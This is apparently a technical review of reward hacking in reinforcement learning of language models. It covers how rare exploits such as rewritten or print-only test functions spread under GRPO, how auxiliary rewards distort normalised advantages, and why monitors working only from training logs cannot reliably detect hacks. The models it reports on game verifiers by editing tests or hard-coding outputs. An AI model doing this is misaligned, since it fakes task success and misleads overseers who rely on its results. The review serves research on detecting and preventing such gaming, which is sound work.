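Training cannot reinforce a hack that the model never samples. If each response is a hack with probability $h$, independently of the others, the chance that $N$ responses include at least one is

$$1-(1-h)^N$$

If the 0.09% exploit rate from the LeetCode environment applies to every prompt, the chance of at least one exploit is 1.4% in a group of 16 responses, 5.6% in a group of 64, and about 21% in a step of 256. Over 20 steps, the chance is 99%. Finding the exploit would then take only a small part of the 80 to 100 steps before the takeover, and most of those steps would go into making it common.

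Both assumptions overstate the model's chances of finding the hack. The 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no more reward than any other failed response. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the first rewarded hack would take about 22 steps on average. Rates also differ between prompts. If all the hacks came from 1% of the prompts, where the model hacked in 9% of its responses, the chance of a hack per step would be 12% instead of 21%, and groups with at least one hack would average nearly two.

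Finding no hacks in a sample taken before training is therefore weak evidence that none will appear during training. Even if 1,000 responses contain no hack, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, more than half of training steps with 256 responses each would contain at least one hack.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how quickly rare behaviour can spread. Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. The word was different in each run.

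| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" appeared nearly half the time by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be exploited. That goes further than the data, since the rarest hack tested had a probability of 0.16%. A hack with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in a run of this length. A rewarded word is also an unusually easy hack, since it fits into almost any story.

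EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried using importance sampling to estimate exploit rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with an opening that tends to lead to an exploit, let the model continue, and counted the exploits. They weighted each exploit by the probability that the model would write the opening itself, divided by the probability that the opening's source would write it. If the source writes an opening 10% of the time and the model would write it once in a million responses, each resulting exploit counts as 0.00001.

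Early in training, these estimates were hundreds to about 100,000 times too low. The openings contained reasoning about how to exploit the task, but most early exploits did not begin that way. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning in 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no word like "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the validator. The trend in the estimates was more useful and correctly predicted which types of exploit would become common. But this was an easy test, because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it remains unclear whether the trend would give warning of exploits in a reinforcement learning run.

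### When the hacked share grows

Once a hack appears in the batch, training makes both the hack and correct responses more probable. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for which gains faster. Let $p$ be the acceptance rate, $q$ the hacked share, and $z$ the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a hack to the probability of a correct response. The hacked share grows whenever $z$ increases.

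For correct responses ($G$), hacks ($H$) and failures ($N$), let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the logarithm of each class's probability. Each is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of that class fastest. If training follows the gradient of the acceptance rate exactly, $z$ changes at the rate

$$\dot z = (s_H - s_G)\cdot\nabla p$$

There are two ways to write $\nabla p$. Adding up the passes gives $p\,[(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H]$, and subtracting the failures from one gives $-(1-p)\,s_N$. Taking $1-p$ parts of the first and $p$ parts of the second yields

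$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big[\,s_G - s_N + q\,(s_H - s_G)\,\big]$$

and therefore

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$, the reward variance, sets the speed, and the bracket determines the direction.

Leakage is positive if the change that favours correct responses over failures also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, suppose a maths verifier reads only the final number. Learning to end with a number in the expected format makes correct responses more common, but it may help bare guesses more than worked solutions. Leakage is negative if learning to do the task shifts probability away from hacks.

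Hack bias is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes. As long as the directions stay the same, the bias grows with that share, so hacking can speed up its own growth.

In a small example with a single prompt, one adjustable number sets the log-odds of a correct response against failure, and another sets the log-odds of a hack against failure. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the passes, and a rare hack becomes rarer relative to correct responses.

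Now suppose there are $M$ similar prompts. Each needs its own solution, with its own adjustable number, but one hack with a single number works on all of them. Leakage shrinks to $-1/M$ and hack bias becomes $q(1+1/M)$, so the hacked share grows as soon as

$$q > \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 100 prompts, the threshold is about 1%. In the LeetCode environment, the untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems and hacked in at most 0.09% of its responses, a hacked share of at most 0.45%. At a share of 0.45%, the formula implies that the hack becomes more common relative to correct responses from the start if it works on more than about 220 problems. It works on all 992. The example exaggerates the hack's advantage, because a real model also learns programming skills that help with many problems at once.

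Still, it offers a reason why hacking in *Wrong the Same Way* rose with the number of prompts that shared an exploit. It may also explain why EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found it harder than expected to produce hacking with reinforcement learning. The group had built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. Yet Qwen3-4B hacked readily in the LeetCode environment, where a single trick worked on every problem.

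The example also suggests why takeovers look sudden. When $M$ is large and the hack is rare, its log-odds rise at a speed roughly proportional to its probability, so the hack rate stays almost flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

The hacked share can grow without reducing the number of correct responses. Moya and colleagues show that correct responses become rarer only when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, that is, when the rising hacked share $q$ removes more correct responses than the rising acceptance rate $p$ adds. Suppose half of all responses pass and 20% of the passes are hacks, so 40% of responses are correct. If the acceptance rate rises by 4 percentage points and the hacked share by 3, correct responses increase to 41.6%. If the acceptance rate rises by the same amount but the hacked share rises by 10 points, they fall to 37.8%.

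The condition is more useful for understanding a takeover than for forecasting one. The analysis follows the exact gradient without sampling, so even a one-in-a-billion hack starts growing immediately. It also assumes a fixed verifier and an update without GRPO's standardising, clipping or a KL penalty. The result is also local. The three directions change as the model learns, so a condition that holds at step 10 may fail at step 60. To estimate the two terms, someone would first have to sort responses into hacks and correct work.

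### Failed hacks, retreat and return

In Wu and Tang (2026), *From Rebound to Remedy*, hacking failed at first and came back later. Wu and Tang also used LeetCode problems with a replaceable test function, but they trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which date from before RLVR became a standard part of training. From the first step, both models rewrote the tests in a large fraction of their responses. Most of these rewrites earned no reward because they contained real assertions that the model's own solution failed.

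Between about steps 10 and 25, the models rewrote the tests less often and made honest attempts instead, though few succeeded. Rewriting then returned, this time with test functions that printed results instead of asserting anything and so could not fail, and hacking soon dominated. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its responses when it could change the tests. When it could not change them, it solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% after training without the loophole.

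Wu and Tang suggest that the models indirectly learned what a passing output looks like from their honest attempts in the middle phase. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes something similar: before any hacking is visible, a model learns to assess correctness and to predict what the faulty reward will accept. But selection alone could produce the three phases. The early updates penalise failed rewrites and may suppress similar ones that only print. Once failed rewrites are rare, any rewrite that only prints earns full reward and becomes more common. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

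Wu and Tang show that scarce legitimate reward brings the hacking back. At each step, they let at most $C$ correct responses contribute to the update, with $C$ between 50 and 10, or about 20% to 4% of the 256 responses. In both models, a lower cap shortened the retreat from hacking and made hacking return earlier. Since the problems stayed the same, this isolates the effect of scarce legitimate reward. The cap weakens the push towards correct responses and leaves the push towards hacks in place.

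Easier problems had the opposite effect on Phi-4-mini. On a mixture of easy and medium problems, it kept solving them and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return to hacking.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a larger test of the effect of difficulty in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a newer version of their LeetCode environment, with ten seeds for each of three datasets of equal size. On the hardest dataset, where the model started at 20% accuracy, hacking took over in all ten runs. On the easiest, where it started at 49%, hacking took over in six of ten, and about 70 steps later on average across the experiment. Part of this difference arises because they count a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct responses, which takes more hacks when more responses are correct.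 But when they extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, hack rates on the test problems hardly changed, so easier data seem to have done more than delay the takeover.

An exploit may also take over sooner when the task is very easy. In another experiment by Prime Intellect, the model earned a visible reward for following writing instructions and a hidden one for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. With only the easiest instruction, which it always satisfied, this took 47 steps. With seven instructions and partial credit, which allowed steady progress, it took 77.

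Prime Intellect also added a rule against the letter "v", which encouraged the hack even though "silver" contains a "v", apparently because the rule made it harder for the model to improve at the visible task. These results fit the idea that hacks spread fastest when the model can learn little from honest work. However, the hidden reward was separate from the visible one, so a response could earn both. With a pass/fail verifier, a response that is already correct earns no extra reward for hacking.

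### Predicting the onset of hacking

In Prime Intellect's word experiment, the initial rate ranked the words correctly because the model, prompt and training settings were the same in every run. Comparisons between models are less reliable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found cases where the model with the higher initial hack rate took much longer to reach what the paper calls the onset, the point where half of a model's responses are hacks.

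The other experiments suggest several reasons. A model can attempt an exploit often without succeeding, as Phi-4-mini did in its first rewrites. Two models with exploit rates near zero can behave differently under training, as Khalifa and colleagues' models did depending on whether their fine-tuning data included bad examples. The number of correct responses and the number of prompts on which the same exploit works also matter.

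An average over all hacks can also hide the one that will spread. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model some example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. Before training, most of the wrong programs that passed were ordinary faulty attempts. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer but later dominated.

*SimHack* tries to predict the onset of hacking by simulating how it spreads between prompts. For each prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws a group of responses from these probabilities, computes standardised advantages as GRPO does, and updates the log-odds. The outcome on one prompt also shifts the probabilities on others, by amounts learned from records of real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

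The researchers collected 325 runs with 33 combinations of settings, nearly all in the LeetCode environment with replaceable tests. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other combinations. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used the median of five real runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by 23.5%. Even five runs are evidently too few to estimate the onset precisely, so one clean trial run is weak evidence that the exploit will not take over.

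One of the eight combinations, which used a lower learning rate, makes both methods look slightly better than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, and without it their average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. When a run never reaches 50% hacking, the paper sets the onset to the last step, so most runs with this combination probably never reached 50%. If so, reducing the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 was enough to keep hacking below 50% in most runs until training ended, though it also slows learning of the task.

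The onset also depends on a definition of hacking that is broader than the strict one. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts to replace the tests, as well as correct solutions whose replacement tests would have let wrong code pass. The model in *Steering RL Training* often both solved the problem and replaced the tests. In a model like that, half of the responses may count as hacks before half are hacks in the strict sense.

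The onset came earlier with larger groups, partly because each step sampled more responses. With 16 prompts per step, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 raises the number of responses from 256 to 1,024. If 0.09% of responses are hacks, the chance that a step includes one rises from 21% to 60%. GRPO also gives a lone hack about twice the advantage in a group of 64 as in a group of 16. But each step uses four times as many responses, so an onset after fewer steps may not mean an onset after fewer responses. If the 256 responses per step are instead divided into four groups of 64, the chance that a step includes a hack stays at 21%, as long as all prompts have the same hack rate.

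The order of the prompts also mattered. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many of the alternatives. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking, but they replaced the hard problems, whereas an easy-first order leaves them for the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that by the time correct responses become scarce, the model has already discovered the hack. Mixing hard problems with easier ones throughout the run would avoid this.

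They also used the simulator to choose four promising orders from a hand-designed set, then trained real models with them. The onset took 96.6% more steps on average than with four standard orders. Accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not come from the models learning less.

The simulator takes little compute to run, but collecting its data takes much more. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The initial probabilities required 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. That is as much sampling as in roughly 20 of the larger model's training runs, though without the weight updates. The method suits a team that wants to compare many settings on the same prompts. It needs reference runs in which the exploit has already spread and a detector has labelled it, so it cannot predict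 the takeover of an exploit that nobody has found.

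## Adding further reward terms under normalisation

Hacks spread fastest where correct responses are rare, and that rarity also changes how rewards combine. Many training runs add smaller rewards to the verifier's reward, for example for using the right format, keeping the response short or, in agents, predicting what an action will do. Developers usually give such an auxiliary reward a small weight so that it cannot compete with the task reward, but under GRPO the weight may have no effect.

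### Why the weight cancels

Suppose that success is worth 1 and that all four responses in a group fail. With the task reward alone, this is a zero-variance group and causes no update. Now add auxiliary rewards of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.015 and their standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.015^2 + 0.005^2 + 0.005^2 + 0.015^2}{3}} = 0.0129$$

The table gives the resulting advantages, and those for auxiliary rewards ten times as large.

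| Auxiliary rewards | Standardised advantages | Centred advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 | −0.15, −0.05, +0.05, +0.15 |

Multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten scales both the deviations and $\sigma$ by the same factor, so the standardised advantages stay the same. Only the constant $\epsilon$ in GRPO's denominator limits this invariance. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the weight has to shrink about ten-thousandfold before $\epsilon$ has a noticeable effect.

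If the first response had succeeded, the rewards would be 1.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A difference of 0.01 in the auxiliary reward would then shift the advantage by 0.02. In the group of failures, the same difference shifts it by 0.77, which is 38 times as much.

Groups with no success are common on hard tasks. At a success rate of 5%, they make up 81% of groups of four. The added reward alone also determines the advantages when every response passes, so in a run saturated with hacks, a reward for brevity would mainly select the shortest hack. Dynamic sampling removes both kinds of group only if it looks at the task reward alone, because the added reward makes the total rewards differ.

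In a small GRPO run, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on 100 grade-school maths problems and was rewarded only for putting the answer in the requested tags. After 100 steps, the share of responses with the right format had risen from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy had fallen from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that fall came in the first 20 steps. In a companion run that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Each run used a single seed. The model could already solve about a quarter of the problems, so many groups in the companion run probably contained a correct answer, which would have limited the format reward's influence.

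### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests the same problem on much harder tasks. The title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that allows up to 50 steps. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction against what happened. With $\Phi_t$ as the score at step $t$, the auxiliary reward was

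$$r_t = 0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The intermediate scores cancel over a whole episode, so the total can never exceed 0.1, which is small compared with a reward of 10. But the training code treated each step as a separate sample and standardised over all the steps in a group, up to 200 of them, so it used the step-by-step differences rather than their small sum.

Wang trained Qwen3-4B for 150 updates with groups of four. The table gives the success rate in the last six evaluations during training and in a larger evaluation of the final model on 140 games.

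| Prediction reward | Advantages | Last six evaluations | 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Standardised | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Standardised | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Standardised, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Yes | Centred only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | Centred only | 52.6% | 57.9% |

With standardisation, success climbed to 34% by step 25, then fell to exactly 0% at step 85. Advantages in all-fail groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar magnitude, and all three runs collapsed. The runs with larger groups and those with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

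The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that favours predictable situations succeeds less often, and its failures create more groups where only the prediction reward varies. In the runs that logged it, the share of all-fail groups eventually reached 100%. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also took fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, so it would have scored better on a check of surface behaviour.

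Dropping the all-fail groups prevented the collapse. Wang attributes the remaining ten-point gap to the discarded samples and to pressure from the prediction reward in mixed groups. The gap may be smaller, since this agent was only about two points below the baseline in the larger evaluation.

Intervening late did not work. Wang switched a collapsed agent to centred advantages for 50 steps, but its success rate was still 0% in every evaluation. Slowly reducing the prediction reward's weight to zero also failed, whereas removing that reward early, before success began to fall, left the agent at 40.1% success. A warning rule that combined falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and episodes close to the step limit detected three further collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

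The comparison of standardised and centred advantages changes only one setting, so it is the cleanest evidence so far that the choice of estimator can determine whether an exploit takes over. However, it concerns an auxiliary reward, not hacks of a pass/fail verifier. Results from other estimators are consistent with it. RLOO, PPO and REINFORCE++ did not collapse with the same prediction reward, while GiGPO, which also compares individual steps and divides by the group's standard deviation, did. REINFORCE++ standardises over the batch, so the danger seems to come from dividing by a single group's standard deviation.

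Wang notes that the weight cancels only while the prediction reward dominates the differences within a group. A penalty for invalid actions also varied within groups, and the runs did not log how much each term contributed. But the baseline had the same penalty and never collapsed, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse. The study does not show that every dense reward fails, and other researchers have used some successfully. It also does not show that the prediction reward helps once the advantages are centred. Most versions were run with only one seed, all the main comparisons used Qwen3 models, and the training budget was a quarter of the usual one.

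The failure can also occur without all-fail groups. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a continuous task score, the standardised prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and centring restored it to 59.4%. A control experiment in ALFWorld replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4% but never to zero, which suggests that full collapse requires a reward the agent can learn to control.

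Wang also moved the prediction task out of the reward and into a separate supervised loss. Success averaged 59.5% over three seeds, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. Training on shuffled predictions or random words did at least as well on average, so the gain did not come from learning to predict. This approach can also fail. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the true predictions ended at zero success.

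### When the size of a reward carries information

Standardising can also distort a reward that is used on its own. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to search the news and forecast events by giving a probability for each outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

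This property depends on how much more a bad miss costs than a small one. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the forecasts in a large group cluster around 80%. If the event happens, a forecast of $p$ has a Brier score of $2(1-p)^2$, which changes at a rate of $4(1-p) = 0.8$. If it doesn't happen, the score is $2p^2$ and changes at a rate of $4p = 3.2$. The rewards are therefore spread four times as widely when the unlikely outcome occurs. Standardising removes that difference, leaving the unlikely outcome with a quarter of its proper influence. In general, the update aims at

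$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs. In the example, the target becomes $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4)$, or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives a target of 98%, so the forecasts drift towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast. Centring leaves the expected direction of the update intact.

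Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. The Brier score was 0.763 with it and 0.673 without it. About half of that gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score of 2. With the division, 121 of 3,188 answers were unusable, compared with 3 without it. But a second pair of runs, trained on a logarithmic score, had a similar gap (0.779 with the division and 0.687 without) and few unusable answers in either version. On forecasts that were valid in both versions, accuracy did not differ significantly, but the models trained with the division were too confident in the outcome they ranked most likely. A pass/fail test of the top answer would not detect this overconfidence.

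### Normalising each term separately

Adding several rewards together creates a different problem when their scales differ. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1. It correlates at $1/5.1 = 0.20$ with the first reward and $5/5.1 = 0.98$ with the second, so GRPO mostly optimises the second. Centring alone doesn't help, because it doesn't change the ratio of the two standard deviations.

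Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, standardise each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_m \frac{r_{m,i} - \bar r_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $m$ indexes the rewards. Both rewards in the example now have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The method was tested on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words, and in one example it returned only an English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. Under MO-GRPO, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. A judge model preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 35.6% for GRPO.

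*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve detail that GRPO loses when there are several rewards. In a group of two responses with two pass/fail rewards, if one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other +0.71 whether it satisfies one criterion or both. GDPO first standardises each reward separately, which gives that response +0.71 for one criterion and +1.41 for both. It then standardises the advantages over the whole batch to keep them from growing with the number of rewards. Without this final step, training sometimes failed to converge.

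In five runs on tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on both correctness and format when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. On AIME problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for one model and 2.3% for another. *APE* (2026) has since adopted GDPO for rewriting prompts for image models, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions by searching.

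Separate normalisation has a drawback, which appears in the group of four when the first response succeeds with an auxiliary reward of 0.00 and the others fail with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The table gives the advantages before any scaling over the batch.

| Method | Success, 0.00 | Failure, 0.01 | Failure, 0.02 | Failure, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | +1.50 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
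| Separate terms, equal weights | +0.34 | −0.89 | −0.11 | +0.66 |
| Separate terms, auxiliary weight 0.1 | +1.38 | −0.54 | −0.46 | −0.38 |

With equal weights, the failed response with the highest auxiliary reward gets a larger advantage than the only successful one. Multiplying the auxiliary reward by 0.1 before standardising would change nothing, because standardising cancels the factor. The weight must be applied afterwards, as in GDPO. It then also shrinks the auxiliary advantages in a group where every response fails, reducing the largest from 1.16 to 0.12. When nearly every group fails, GDPO's last step can undo part of this reduction, because scaling over the batch enlarges the remaining advantages.

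Wang tested a variant of this kind, with the prediction reward standardised separately and its contribution capped. The agents did not collapse, but with two seeds they solved 27.9% and 32.1% of the 140 games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines. The capped advantages were smaller than the harmless ones in the centred run, so their size alone doesn't explain the lower solve rates. Wang argues that standardising keeps the pressure constant even when the predictions hardly differ, whereas a centred reward shrinks as the differences shrink.

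Liu and colleagues found centring inadequate in the tool-use task, where it matched GDPO's gains in correctness but the model failed to learn the format. The two findings are compatible. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so centring left format with little influence, even though the developers wanted the model to learn it. Separate normalisation suits a small reward that deserves more influence, but it can worsen reward hacking if the model can satisfy that reward without doing the task.

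Even well-chosen weights may fail if one reward is much easier to earn than the other, because the model tends to maximise the easy one first. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. With a pass/fail verifier, a response would earn its format reward only if it also passed. In an all-fail group every auxiliary reward is then zero, so normalisation has no differences to inflate. The drawback is that the model gets no credit for good format until it can do the task. A response that passed by hacking the verifier would also earn the format reward.

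### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some auxiliary rewards compare a response with the others in its group, such as a bonus for being different. With these rewards, even centring changes the objective, because each response affects the others' rewards and therefore the baseline subtracted from its own reward.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect for itself and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other responses can expect when $y$ is in the group. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is

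$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The true gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = 1$. GRPO and RLOO have $\alpha = -1/(K-1)$, so they lower the probability of responses that raise the rewards of the others in the group.

For a bonus based on the distance between pairs of responses, a response gives the others as much as it receives. The true gradient therefore counts the bonus twice, and GRPO counts it $1 - 1/(K-1)$ times. The fraction that survives is

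$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

which is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and 47% for groups of 16. With two responses, both receive the same bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it. A developer who adds such a bonus to keep honest attempts alive beside a hack gets less than half the intended effect at any group size.

Their correction, Team-GRPO, sets each response's advantage to $K$ times the change in the group's mean reward from adding that response to the group. For bonuses computed from pairs, this needs no further model calls, but a judge that scores the whole group has to run $K$ more times. The updates are also noisier, with up to about twice the variance of RLOO in groups of four or more.

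Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys, with two responses per question. GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. The error fell to 0.08 with Team-GRPO. A larger coefficient on the bonus can sometimes achieve the same effect without a new estimator. Tripling the coefficient restores the intended weight of a symmetric bonus in groups of four, but no coefficient works for groups of two or, in general, for rewards that multiply quality by diversity.

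## Measuring hacking during a run and in the trained model

Whichever rewards a run combines, its developers have to find out whether the model earns them by doing the task. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no method that uses only the run's log can be guaranteed to detect hacks, identify them, or make them rarer without losing correct responses. This holds even if the log records every prompt, response, reward and gradient.

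### Why a complete log is not enough

Suppose the task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, and neither the prompt nor the tests cover halves. In a group of 16 responses, eight functions round 2.5 up to 3, and six round it to the even neighbour, 2, as Python's built-in function does. The verifier accepts these 14 and rejects the other two, which crash. How many of the 14 accepted responses are hacks depends on what the customer wants.

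| What the customer wants | Correct passes | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, because halves never occur | 14 | 0 |
| Halves rounded up | 8 | 6 |
| Halves rounded to the even neighbour | 6 | 8 |

The log is the same for all three customers. Training starts from the same weights and, with the same random seed, the model samples the same responses. The verifier gives those responses the same rewards, so the algorithm makes the same update, and the weights are identical at the next step and, by induction, at every later one.

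An alarm computed from the log therefore goes off for all three customers or for none. It either raises a false alarm for the customer who never uses halves or misses the hacks for the other two. If training or the monitor involves randomness, the alarm's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate for the same reason.

Knowing that hacks exist does not help to identify them. Let $R(y)$ be the verifier's reward for a response and $c(y)$ its true correctness, both 0 or 1. Swapping the labels of all the passes gives another labelling,

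$$c'(y) = R(y) - c(y)$$

which fits the log equally well. The customers who want halves rounded up and rounded to even are such a pair. Any verdict on a given pass is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so a monitor must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

The swap also rules out what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which means making hacks less probable without making correct responses less probable. One customer needs an update that suppresses rounding to even and preserves rounding up, and the other needs the opposite. A controller that works from the log makes the same update for both.

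These results are close to common sense, but they apply to any statistic or penalty computed from the weights and the rewards. They don't show that monitors fail in practice, because the proofs assume that every labelling of the passes remains possible, and outside knowledge rules some out. A developer can settle the question about halves by asking the customer. A judge model that classifies deleting a test as cheating also uses outside knowledge, as does a classifier trained on labelled hacks.

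Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on an artificial task where they knew every label. At first, the verifier accepted two thirds of the responses, and 30% of those were hacks. Acceptance rose throughout the run, while correctness rose and then fell. When hacks initially made up 10% of the accepted responses, correctness kept rising, and when they made up 50%, it fell from the beginning. The reward rose in all three cases.

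### Signals that call for a closer look

Mean reward, the spread of rewards within groups, KL distance from the reference model and response length are all easy to plot during a run. Each can change when hacking begins, but also for reasons unrelated to hacking.

A jump in reward may mean that the model has learned a new skill or found an exploit. The spread of rewards across a prompt's responses shrinks as the prompt saturates, whether with correct responses or with hacks. Hacking can make responses shorter, if the model skips the work, or longer, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where the model learned to pad its explanations. GRPO's division by response length can also make wrong answers longer without any hack.

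KL distance does provide one guarantee, though a weak one. If $K$ is the distance for whole responses, averaged over prompts, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the hack rate $p_H$ can be from the reference model's:

$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

At $K = 0.02$, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. At $K = 2$, the limit is 100 points, so it no longer constrains the difference. A 1,000-token response reaches $K = 2$ with an average of 0.002 per token. A larger $K$ is compatible with any hack rate, since learning to do the task also changes the model.

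These signals still help in deciding when to read responses and which ones to read. A sudden rise in reward on prompts that the model had always failed is a good place to start. Warning rules can also work if earlier runs show how the signals behave when training goes wrong. Wang's rule for the prediction reward, for example, drew on runs whose collapse Wang had already confirmed from the success rate.

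### Checking a sample of passes

The most direct way to measure hacking is to sample passing responses at random and judge them by a method not used in the reward. Suppose 65% of responses pass and a reviewer finds 15 hacks among 100 randomly chosen passes. Then about 15% of passes are hacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 24%. Multiplying by the 65% pass rate gives hacks as a share of all responses, about 10%, with an interval of 6 to 15%. With samples of this size, even a rise from 15 to 25 hacks between two checkpoints could be due to chance. Several responses to the same prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, because they tend to share an exploit.

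In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, leaving out this check would have reversed the conclusion, since acceptance rose to nearly 100% while correctness collapsed.

For code, the check can be a larger set of hidden tests, a judge model or a search for edited test files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared all three with human review on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. The judge model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests can still catch an ordinary mistake that happens to pass the visible tests, like the median function that works only for odd-length lists, which a judge model checking for cheating may not flag.

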